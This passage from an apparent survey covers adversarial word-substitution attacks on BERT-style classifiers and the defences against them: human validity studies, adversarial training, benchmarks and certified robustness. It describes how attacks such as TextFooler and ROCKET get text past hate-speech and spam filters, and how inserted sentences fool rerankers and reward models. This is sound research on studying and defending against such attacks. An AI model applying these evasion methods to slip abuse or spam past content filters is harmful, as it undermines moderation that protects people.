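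The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is untrue. They argue that it still overestimates how many attacks are valid, partly because several acceptable changes in one sentence can add up to an unacceptable one. But valid replacements tend to cluster in texts that are easier to reword, which pushes the formula towards an underestimate. If workers accepted 48% of the replacements in half of the texts and none in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but two-word attacks would be valid 11.5% of the time instead of 5.8%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, although the low ratings for single replacements do not depend on the formula.

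TextFooler succeeded partly because its sentence check compares each version of the text only with the previous one, which lets the text drift from the original. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare each version with the original, at the same threshold, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences reduced it to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp. The researchers considered thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 too strict because workers had accepted many changes with lower scores.

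### A defence made of random synonyms

Hauser and colleagues also argued that if a cheap defence stops most of the attacks, the attacks reveal little about BERT beyond its unfamiliarity with odd words. Their defence has two steps:

1. During training, it uses gradients to find the most important words in each text, up to 40% of them. It replaces each with a random word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine above 0.5 with the original's, favouring the less similar ones, and trains on both versions of the text.
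2. When the finished classifier receives a text, the defence makes eight copies and replaces a random 40% of the words in each in a similar way. It adds up the logits for the eight copies and returns the label with the highest total.

| Defence against TextFooler | Success rate, AG News | Success rate, Yelp | Clean accuracy, AG News | Clean accuracy, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 90.5% | 94.6% | 97.3% |
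| Step 1 | 52.4% | 29.8% | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 3.9% | 4.4% | 93.8% | 96.6% |

The full defence also kept the success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack below 5%, but in these tests both attacks could only use substitutes with a word similarity of at least 0.5. That limit alone had cut BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News from 79.4% to 20.7%.

A more serious limitation is that the attacks searched for texts that fooled the classifier without step 2, and the researchers then checked how many of those texts step 2 corrected. A real attacker would query the whole system. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect such attacks to remain difficult, but they did not test them.

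The defence also gives little evidence about whether the texts kept their meaning. The words that TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the AG News training data, while the words it inserted occurred a median of 18 times. This supports the view that the attack relies on rare words. But a rare synonym can be good English, and a classifier that fails on one has made a real mistake.

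### The same meaning or the same label

An adversarial example must have the same correct answer as the original text, but it doesn't have to keep the whole meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest reader study of these attacks, measured both. It surveyed 378 people about film and business reviews of up to 50 words, which nine attacks had altered to fool a smaller relative of BERT. Most developers of word-level attacks had used between two and 20 readers.

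| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Genetic algorithm, faster version | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |

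Across all nine attacks, readers gave 71.9% of the altered texts the original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the other 28.1% failed as attacks. But readers also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points of the 28.1%.

How well TextFooler does depends heavily on whether its altered texts must keep their meaning or only their sentiment. Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of its successes preserve meaning. But readers identified the original sentiment almost as often as with unaltered texts, so most of its successes on short reviews were probably real errors by the model, even if the texts were poor paraphrases.

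BAE and CLARE scored much lower, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both take their words from a masked language model, which is not trained to preserve meaning. Readers suspected these two attacks less often than TextFooler, which suggests that the language model made the texts more natural but less likely to fit the correct label. BERT-Attack's low score may be partly due to the study's use of TextAttack, whose version of BERT-Attack lacks the original's antonym filter.

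Sentiment is a lenient test of whether an altered text keeps its meaning, because a review usually contains several clues to its sentiment. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) included harder tasks as well in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of altered texts for five language tasks. They used 14 attack methods and had people check the output of the automatic ones. Five annotators labelled each text, which entered the benchmark only if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

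According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the altered texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The detailed figures do not support this, because automatic filters removed most of the texts before anyone read them. Of every 100 successful word-level attacks on sentiment, the filters removed about 62 because they did not also fool two other models, and 16 because they changed more than 15% of the words. Annotators saw the remaining 22 or so and rejected 12. On MNLI, they saw about 19 of every 100 and rejected nearly 14.

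People rejected a little over half of the sentiment texts they read and about 70% of the MNLI pairs. These shares may not be typical of the attacks' raw output. If an alteration changes the correct answer, good models should all change their answers, so the test on other models lets such texts through more easily. The cap on changed words has the opposite effect because it removes the most heavily altered texts.

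### Evaluations since 2024

Later evaluations give little evidence that the problem has been solved. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that can delete words or replace them using masked language models. Human judges found that only 7% of its altered texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The attack's developers suspect that the language model supplied antonyms and unrelated words, and that the deletions caused much of the nonsense. All the judged texts came from a fact-checking dataset, where changing one name or number can make a true claim false. Of these texts, 96% were generated to attack an adversarially trained model, which may have forced more drastic changes.

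Changes drawn from a language model's rephrasings may preserve more of a text's meaning. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) presents TREPAT, an attack that has a language model rephrase the text, splits the rephrasings into small changes and applies them one at a time until the classifier changes its decision. Annotators judged TREPAT's texts closer in meaning to the original than those of older attacks, mostly variants of BERT-Attack, in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This result is relative, so a text judged closer may still have changed the meaning. The annotators also agreed with each other on meaning only 75% of the time.

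It is also unclear whether better thresholds could replace human readers. Hauser and colleagues found that replacements with higher word and sentence similarity scores were more likely to be acceptable. But *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), a study of attacks that tamper with a model's training data, found only a weak correlation between Universal Sentence Encoder scores and human judgements. Many of the texts in that study were complete rewrites, so a threshold that works for single-word changes may not work for more extensive ones.

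### The valid examples that remain

Strict rules reduce the number of successful attacks but do not eliminate them. TFAdjusted still fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of texts, with changes as small as "film" to "films". The Adversarial GLUE annotators also approved some examples, including one in which replacing "chest" with "torso" in a question about getting fit made a model treat two different questions as equivalent.

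This reply is correct, and it means the title "BERT is Robust!" cannot be literally true. An attacker who sends many messages may need only a few to work. The rate of valid successes is hard to determine, though. Workers rated TFAdjusted's texts at about 4 on average, so some must have fallen below the pass mark. But the thresholds also block acceptable changes, and the attack drew all its candidates from one set of word vectors. An attack with a better supply of true synonyms might find more valid examples under equally strict rules.

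The larger BERT model averaged 33.7 on Adversarial GLUE, compared with 85.8 on the ordinary versions of the tasks. A low score was to be expected, because Wang and colleagues had kept only those automatically altered texts that fooled other BERT and RoBERTa models. The result shows that models share weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often an attack on a new text would succeed.

### What a spammer needs

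Another reply is that the right constraints depend on what the attacker is trying to do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made this case before most of the attacks on BERT existed, mainly with images in mind. They described five situations, from the most restricted attacker to the freest:

- the attacker receives an input and may make only changes that nobody could notice;
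- the attacker receives an input and may change it in any way that preserves its content;
- the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine;
- the attacker may submit anything that carries a particular content, such as working malware;
- the attacker may submit anything at all.

One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a boxing match and has to get past a copyright detector. The viewers will put up with odd cropping or a large border because they want to see the match. Morris and colleagues give a similar example for text, an illegally shared PDF whose readers do not mind alterations.

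Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, applied the argument to language. A person posting abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and it does not matter if the text looks strange. The researchers therefore treat fooling the filter, preserving the message and using few queries as primary goals, and small changes and fluent wording as secondary.

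This answers complaints about grammar and suspicion well, but it strengthens the objection about meaning. An attacker who needs the message to survive can't use a substitution that garbles it. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is an offensive sentence about a toaster, in which PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer". Their own method, ROCKET, imitates what people do on real platforms. It adds spaces or stray characters inside words, swaps letters and appends harmless words such as "peace", so the insult stays readable.

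They tested several attacks on filters that reveal only their decision. The table gives success rates for four of their tasks.

| Attack | Untrustworthy news | Hate speech | Spam | Sensitive e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.4% | 10.4% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 7.0% | 56.8% | 2.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 0.2% | 85.4% | 0.0% | 79.9% |
| ROCKET | 7.2% | 72.4% | 1.1% | 84.5% |

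ROCKET did not always succeed more often than BERT-Attack, but it needed far fewer queries, averaging 19 per hate-speech text compared with 139. None of the attacks got much spam past the filter. TextFooler used an average of 962 queries per spam e-mail and almost always failed. Its success rates of around 90% on film reviews, where it had access to the model's scores, are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is to a spam filter.

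Some attackers do need to avoid suspicion. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, add fake reviews and phishing e-mails, which must convince a person after passing the filter. For these uses, TextFooler's altered texts are often too odd. All ten of Morris and colleagues' judges thought a person had written "payne has created a beautiful canvas". When TextFooler changed this to "payne has fabricated a sumptuous canvas", and "proves" to "testifies" later in the sentence, six of the ten suspected a computer. Tonni and colleagues collected graded ratings of suspicion for four attacks and trained a model to predict them. In a small experiment, they built its predictions into the attacks, which then produced less suspicious texts.

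## From 2018: training models to resist substitution

The simplest way to prepare a classifier for altered texts is to train it on some. The developer attacks the training texts, adds the altered versions that fooled the model to the training data with their original labels, and trains the model again. This method, called data augmentation, is the most basic form of adversarial training. Adversarial training covers any training on altered inputs or perturbed word vectors chosen to make the model err.

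### Adding attacked texts to the training data

Early results conflicted. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the 25,000 in the IMDB training set, but the retrained network was no more robust. It classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly, so it had apparently memorised them.

TextFooler's developers had slightly more success with BERT. Adding altered texts to the training data raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The BERT-Attack paper reports a larger gain. Training an MNLI classifier further on altered sentence pairs raised its accuracy under BERT-Attack from 7.9% to 23.1%, while its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only from 85.1% to 84.6%.

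Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They attacked all 9,595 MR training sentences and got 7,382 altered texts from TextFooler and 825 from their stricter version, TFAdjusted. They trained five BERT models on the original data and five on each expanded set. On average, the extra texts did not significantly change robustness, but individual models varied a lot, depending on their random starting values and how long they had trained. They suggest that the TextFooler experiment may have compared one model of each kind and happened to get a robust one. Chance could have contributed to the MNLI result too, although a gain of 15 percentage points is harder to explain that way.

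The MNLI figure is also weak because some of the altered pairs may no longer match their original labels. In the BERT-Attack human evaluation, people gave the original answer for only 70% of the altered MNLI pairs. Training on such pairs with their original labels partly teaches the model to ignore changes that alter the correct answer, and the same labels are then used to judge whether it resisted the attack. Wrong labels may also explain why training on TextFooler's texts slightly lowered the MR models' accuracy on ordinary sentences, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

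In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on short film reviews with one to four altered versions of each. Robustness generally improved as they added versions, but levelled off at three or four.

### Why a training set cannot cover the attacks

A text has an enormous number of possible versions even when the attacker may change only 30% of its words. For 13 words of a 44-word news item, with 50 candidates each, the number is

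51¹³ ≈ 1.6 × 10²²

and the attacker can also choose which 13 words to change. A million altered copies of the item would cover less than one in 10¹⁶ of the possibilities, whereas a greedy attack tests at most 50 × 44 = 2,200 versions.

A model does not have to train on every altered version of a text, because learning from one review that "film" and "movie" are interchangeable should help it with others. But a new attack targets the retrained model and searches for its remaining weaknesses, which the old altered texts may not reveal.

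MixADA also trains on blends of pairs of examples, to cover more possible inputs. In a 2021 benchmark of defences, Li and colleagues (a different team from BERT-Attack's, with one member in common) found that MixADA did no better than plain augmentation against TextFooler.

### Training against the worst case: PGD and FreeLB

A more systematic approach is to search for new weaknesses throughout training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L:

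min_θ E[ L(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model, y is the correct label and E is the average over the training data. An attacker looks for the version of x with the highest loss among all permitted alterations, S(x). To prepare for this, training should minimise the loss on that worst version:

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Solving the inner problem exactly would mean searching an enormous set of texts at every training step. The usual shortcut is to perturb the word vectors instead. Let X be the vectors for the words of x, and δ a perturbation of total length at most ε. The objective becomes

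min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Because δ can vary smoothly, the training procedure can use gradients to look for the worst case. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. A small step s changes the loss by about s · g. Among all steps of length α, the one that points along g gives the largest increase, so the best step is αg/‖g‖. If the step takes δ beyond the limit, the procedure shrinks it back to length ε. Writing Π for this shrinking, each update is

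δ ← Π( δ + α g/‖g‖ )

For example, suppose δ has two components and starts at zero, the gradient is (3, 4), α is 0.1 and ε is 0.15. The gradient has length 5, so the first step is (0.06, 0.08). If the gradient keeps its direction, a second step brings δ to (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2. This is more than ε, so the procedure shrinks δ to (0.09, 0.12).

This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, although here its steps increase the loss. After several steps, the model trains on the perturbed vectors with the original label. FreeLB is a variant that updates the model with gradients from all the steps, not only the last. In tests by Wang and colleagues, training with five steps took 3.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning with PGD and 2.6 times as long with FreeLB.

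Neither method needs a list of synonyms or a particular attack to imitate. But most perturbed vectors match no real word, so the model trains on inputs that no attacker could submit. According to Li and colleagues, earlier research on these methods mainly aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

Researchers had typically set ε very low, at 0.01 for instance. Li and colleagues tried higher limits on AG News and found that accuracy under TextFooler rose considerably:

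| Limit ε | PGD, TextFooler | FreeLB, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 36.1% | 45.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% | 45.3% | 42.5% |
| None | 45.2% | 45.8% | 45.3% | 42.5% |

A likely reason is that replacing a word moves its vector to another word's vector, far outside the tiny region the model trained on. Raising the limit from 1 to infinity changes nothing because each step adds at most α to the length of δ. After t steps, δ can be no longer than tα, so the number of steps already limits the search.

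The researchers call FreeLB without a limit FreeLB++. Its accuracy peaked at 30 steps under attack and at five on clean text. Both declined with too many steps, which the researchers attribute to perturbed inputs no longer resembling the original text. Removing the limit generally improved resistance to attacks, but FreeLB resisted BERT-Attack slightly better with the smallest limit than with none.

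### Training on mixtures of synonyms: DNE and ASCC

A limit on length treats every direction alike, although a word's synonyms lie only in certain directions. Two other methods, DNE (Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble) and ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), use a synonym list to choose the region. If a word and its synonyms have vectors v₁, …, v_k, the model trains on mixtures

v = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k, with every λ_j ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_k = 1

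The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the vectors. With three words, it is a triangle with a word at each corner. A training input for "good" might be 50% "good", 30% "fine" and 20% "decent". Each listed synonym is also a point in the hull, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on the others, so a model that is right everywhere in the hull is right for every listed substitution, including several made at once in the same text.

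The weights vary smoothly, so gradient methods work here too. DNE starts from random weights, and it classifies a text by averaging the model's outputs over several random mixtures. ASCC searches for the most damaging weights and favours mixtures dominated by a few words, which are closer to real substitutions.

Because both methods depend on the list, they offer no particular protection against a synonym outside the hull. They also train the model on many mixtures that no text can contain, which may be why they tend to lower clean accuracy. In the 2021 benchmark, ASCC reduced clean accuracy on IMDB from 92.1% to 87.8%, and DNE reduced it to 90.4%.

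### Attacking the model while it trains

Training on real substitutions would be better than training on perturbed vectors if an attack could produce them quickly enough. TextFooler needs one query per word to rank the words, which is too slow to repeat for every text throughout training. A2T (Attacking to Training) is a faster attack designed for use in training. According to Singh and colleagues, it ranks the words by their gradients and takes replacements from counter-fitted embeddings. Like HotFlip, it needs only one backward pass for the ranking.

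Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, trained BERT in a similar way with their own Geometry Attack. The attack tries to move BERT's summary vector for a text in the direction that most increases the loss. It repeats four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the summary vector, which gives the direction.
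2. It picks the word whose own vector has the largest gradient.
3. It asks a pretrained BERT for replacements and keeps those whose cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.5 in counter-fitted embeddings.
4. It inserts the replacement that moves the summary vector furthest in the chosen direction.

The attack can process many texts in parallel, so the researchers could generate new altered texts for each batch of training data. The model then trained on both the original and altered texts. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded against BERT with ordinary training and with this method.

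| Attack | AG News, ordinary | AG News, attacked in training | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, attacked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry Attack | 86.2% | 20.7% | 98.7% | 51.4% |
| TextFooler | 87.6% | 25.1% | 99.0% | 75.3% |
| PWWS | 63.6% | 26.1% | 99.2% | 79.1% |
| BAE | 17.9% | 10.7% | 54.0% | 35.1% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 94.2% to 94.4% on AG News and from 92.3% to 92.0% on IMDB. The gains in robustness are much larger than those from adding a fixed set of altered texts, and they extend to attacks that the model had not trained against. But TextFooler takes its candidates from the same counter-fitted embeddings that filter the Geometry Attack's replacements, so the model had probably seen many of TextFooler's substitutions. PWWS uses WordNet instead, so its lower success rate on AG News is better evidence of general resistance. On IMDB, TextFooler and PWWS still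 fooled the model on at least three-quarters of the reviews.

Meng and colleagues also tested contrastive learning, a preparatory stage that needs no labels. It trains BERT to give a text and its altered version similar summary vectors, and unrelated texts different ones. On AG News, adding this stage to ordinary fine-tuning cut TextFooler's success rate only from 87.6% to 80.7%. Adding it to training with attacks cut the rate even less, from 25.1% to 23.5%. Contrastive learning on texts from another source also helped, but less. TextFooler still fooled an IMDB classifier 95.7% of the time after contrastive learning on Wikipedia descriptions, compared with 87.8% after contrastive learning on the reviews themselves.

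### The 2021 benchmark

By 2021 there were many defences, but their developers had tested them on different attacks with different limits. Li and colleagues compared ten existing defences and FreeLB++ under one set of rules:

- the attacker may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item and 10% in an IMDB review;
- each word has at most 50 candidates;
- the altered text must have a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of at least 0.84 to the original;
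- the number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words.

The researchers considered unlimited attacks an unfair test because some change every word in a text if necessary. They wanted limits that would keep the altered texts reasonable without weakening the attacks too much. They raised the number of candidates until accuracy under attack had almost stopped falling, at around 50.

The table gives accuracy on 1,000 attacked texts from each dataset for plain BERT and eight of the defences. SAFER and RanMASK average the model's outputs over many randomly altered copies of a text.

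| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
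| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Every defence helped, and FreeLB++ did best against TextFooler on both datasets. It also had slightly higher accuracy than plain BERT on unaltered text. But even with limits on the attack, TextFooler succeeded on nearly half of the news items that the FreeLB++ model had classified correctly.

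The best defence also depended on the attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ kept 41.8% accuracy, less than ordinary FreeLB or simple augmentation, while RanMASK kept 49.5%. The augmented model did well on AG News, but on IMDB it had almost no advantage over plain BERT under BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues add that augmentation requires the defender to know which attack to expect, so it may do worse in practice than these results suggest.

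Much of FreeLB++'s lead over PGD comes from removing the limit on the perturbation. The PGD model in the comparison kept its limit. In the experiment that varied the limit, PGD without one reached 45.2% under TextFooler and 45.3% under BERT-Attack on AG News, which would have put it second against both attacks among the defences listed here. A simple change to an old method can overtake newer ones, but developers of a new method often have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals.

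### When the defender does not know the synonyms

DNE, ASCC and SAFER all rely on a list of synonyms, and their developers tested them against attackers that used the same list. Li and colleagues measured the effect of sharing the list. In their main benchmark, the attacker's list came from counter-fitted embeddings and the defender's from ordinary GloVe vectors. They then gave the defender the attacker's list and ran TextFooler on AG News again.

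| Defence | Accuracy under attack, shared list | Accuracy under attack, separate lists | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 14.8 |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 16.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 10.8 |

When the attacker and defender used separate synonym lists, the defences lost more than a third of their advantage over plain BERT's 19.1%, and DNE lost well over half. This happened even though the lists were similar. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms. An attacker who chose unusual substitutes might do more damage.

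Li and colleagues argue that a defender cannot dictate which synonyms an attacker uses, so future tests should keep the defender's list separate from the attacker's. A defender could combine every public list, but the model would then have to give the same answer for more versions of each text. Ordinary GloVe vectors place "east" next to "west", for example, and a model that treats them as interchangeable will make mistakes on unaltered texts. BERT-Attack is a further problem because it has no fixed list and generates its candidates from the context.

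PGD and FreeLB avoid the problem because they need no list. The Geometry Attack's BERT-based search partly avoids it, but its filter still depends on one set of word vectors.

### Removing the dominant direction

In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced PuRe (Purified Representation), which changes how BERT combines the vectors from its last layer and uses no attacks or perturbations in training. In a typical text, these vectors share a strong common direction, and the vectors for frequent words tend to lie close to it. The researchers hypothesise that this dominant direction makes it easy for attackers to push a text across the boundary between two labels.

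PuRe finds this direction separately for each text and removes it. Let X be a table with one row for each token's vector, and let v₁ be the unit vector along which the rows have the largest total squared length, called the first principal component. The new table is

X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

The product Xv₁ measures how far each token extends in the direction v₁, and the formula subtracts each token's component in that direction. For example, if two tokens have vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), their dominant direction is (1, 0), and the subtraction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes the part the tokens share and keeps the difference between them. An extra step then mixes information between the tokens without adding parameters, and the average of the results represents the text. The developer fine-tunes the whole model in the usual way.

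The comparison below uses short film reviews (SST-2) and pairs of news sentences that may or may not be paraphrases (MRPC). The attacks used TextAttack's default settings, without the 2021 benchmark's extra caps.

| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, PWWS | MRPC, clean | MRPC, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 6.3% | 13.8% | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| PGD | 91.2% | 12.6% | 22.3% | 84.1% | 9.9% |
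| FreeLB | 92.2% | 10.8% | 20.9% | 85.5% | 11.5% |
| DNE | 86.7% | 10.9% | 19.7% | 73.0% | 22.0% |
| SAFER | 91.8% | 7.6% | 14.1% | 84.5% | 3.1% |
| PuRe | 90.9% | 30.4% | 36.0% | 82.2% | 17.2% |

PuRe was clearly the best on SST-2, where the strongest of nine rival defences kept 18.1% accuracy under TextFooler. It also took only 1.2 times as long to train as an undefended model. DNE did better than PuRe against TextFooler on MRPC, but its clean accuracy was much lower. The comparison leaves out FreeLB++, the strongest method against TextFooler in the 2021 benchmark, so it does not show that PuRe is better than the best adversarial training.

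It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing the dominant direction. On SST-2, that step alone raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 10.3%, the extra mixing step alone raised it to 16.1%, and both together raised it to 30.4%. PuRe estimates the direction with a fast randomized method. When the researchers computed it exactly, accuracy under TextFooler fell to 24.5% on SST-2 and to 3.9% on MRPC, where the undefended model scored 2.3%. They suspect that the randomness makes the model's responses harder for an attacker to predict. If so, some of the apparent robustness may come from disrupting the attack's search, and an attacker might regain some effectiveness by repeating each query and averaging the scores.

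PuRe helped less with Qwen2.5, a model that reads text only from left to right. Removing one direction raised Qwen2.5's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 5.7% to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%. Removing five added almost nothing more but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%.

### Which training protects against which attack

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. They studied three kinds of model that score texts instead of labelling them: retrievers, which find relevant passages in a large collection; rerankers, which put those passages in a better order; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. Their retriever was a version of BERT, and the other two were larger language models.

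An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds if it gets an irrelevant passage ranked first, and an attack on a reward model succeeds if it makes a rejected answer score higher than the preferred one. The tests covered simple edits (such as typos and swapped words), HotFlip's gradient-guided swaps, swaps proposed by a masked language model, and injection attacks, which insert an unrelated sentence into a good text or the search query into an irrelevant one.

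They then trained the models with PGD, simple edits, HotFlip swaps, injected text or paraphrases. In most cases, they penalised a model if an altered text scored higher than the original. A combined method used all of these techniques except paraphrasing. The first three columns below give the average number of edits the masked-language-model attack needed, so higher is better. The last three give the share of inserted sentences that raised a text's score, so lower is better.

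| Training | Retriever, edits | Reranker, edits | Reward model, edits | Retriever, insertions | Reranker, insertions | Reward model, insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.9 | 87.6 | 48.6 | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 38.5 | 115 | 71.4 | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 35.2 | 111 | 76.2 | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 36.2 | 90.9 | 65.8 | 28.2% | 20.1% | 1.99% |
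| Injected text | 33.9 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 10.2% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 34.1 | 87.5 | 61.3 | 29.6% | 21.1% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 44.0 | 116 | 83.1 | 10.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on simple edits or HotFlip swaps also made models more resistant to the masked-language-model attack, whose substitutions they had never trained on. Training with PGD usually helped less. None of the three methods reliably protected against inserted sentences, and the first two made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to them. Training on injected text nearly eliminated this vulnerability in the reranker and reward model. It also helped the reward model resist word swaps, but it did not help the retriever resist them and made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to them.

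Training on paraphrases gave little protection, which is surprising because paraphrases seem the most natural way to teach a model that different wordings can mean the same thing. They came from a language model that was not set up to fool the target model, so they may have contained few of the changes an attacker would choose.

Combining methods gave the broadest protection, with little effect on ordinary performance. The average score on ordinary tests rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. Tamber and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots, which can learn to exploit errors in a reward model's scores. In one comparison, a language model used as a judge rated answers from the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model better 46.3% of the time, and answers from the other chatbot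 better 42.6% of the time.

But the combined training mainly made attacks take more effort. The masked-language-model attack still succeeded every time against the retriever, 92.4% of the time against the reranker and 97.0% against the reward model. The attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits and test 256 candidates in each. The researchers report that smaller limits can make the same models look more robust than they are.

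## From 2019: proofs that no substitution can change the answer

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on film-review sentences to resist the HotFlip attack, which could make up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The network's accuracy was 74.9% under HotFlip, but fell to 25.8% when they tried every permitted combination of typos, as many as 1.4 million for one sentence.

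The gap was much smaller with up to three synonym swaps instead of typos (76.8% against 74.6%), because no sentence had more than 5,136 versions. But the full search still found errors that HotFlip had missed. For example, replacing "provides" with "gives" in "hollywood too rarely provides" flipped the model's prediction from positive to negative.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration within a stated set can change the model's answer, so nobody has to test every alteration.

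### What a certificate promises

For a text x with the correct label y, a certificate guarantees that

F(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

where S(x) is the set of permitted alterations. The guarantee covers one text at a time and says nothing about alterations outside S(x). Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. A failed proof does not mean that the text is vulnerable, since the method may simply be too cautious. The model's true accuracy against the strongest attack within S(x) therefore lies somewhere between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under any particular attack.

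In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues built S(x) from the near neighbours that Alzantot's genetic attack uses as replacements, but allowed any number of words to change at once. The median IMDB review then has 10³¹ versions, too many to check individually.

A simple solution would be to give all linked words the same vector, so that swapping them could have no effect. But a word's neighbours have neighbours of their own, and following these links put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

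### Passing a box through the network

Both 2019 papers instead used interval bound propagation, a method from image classification. It replaces each number the network computes with a range that is certain to contain it, whichever words the attacker substitutes.

In the version by Jia and colleagues, the method starts by drawing the smallest box around the vectors of a word and its synonyms. Let μ be the centre of the box and r its half-width in each direction. A linear layer, which multiplies its input by a table of weights W and adds b, turns this box into another with

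centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. A negative weight flips a range but does not make it narrower, which is why the signs do not matter for the width. Functions that never decrease, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, can be applied to both ends of a range. At the last layer, the method compares the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for each other label. If the correct label still wins, no permitted substitution can change the answer.

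Here is an invented case with two-number vectors and a single layer. Suppose "good" has the vector (1.0, 0.2), "fine" has (0.8, 0.4) and "decent" has (0.6, 0.2). The box runs from 0.6 to 1.0 in the first direction and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second, so μ = (0.8, 0.3) and r = (0.2, 0.1). The layer computes

- positive = 2a − b
- negative = −a + b + 0.2

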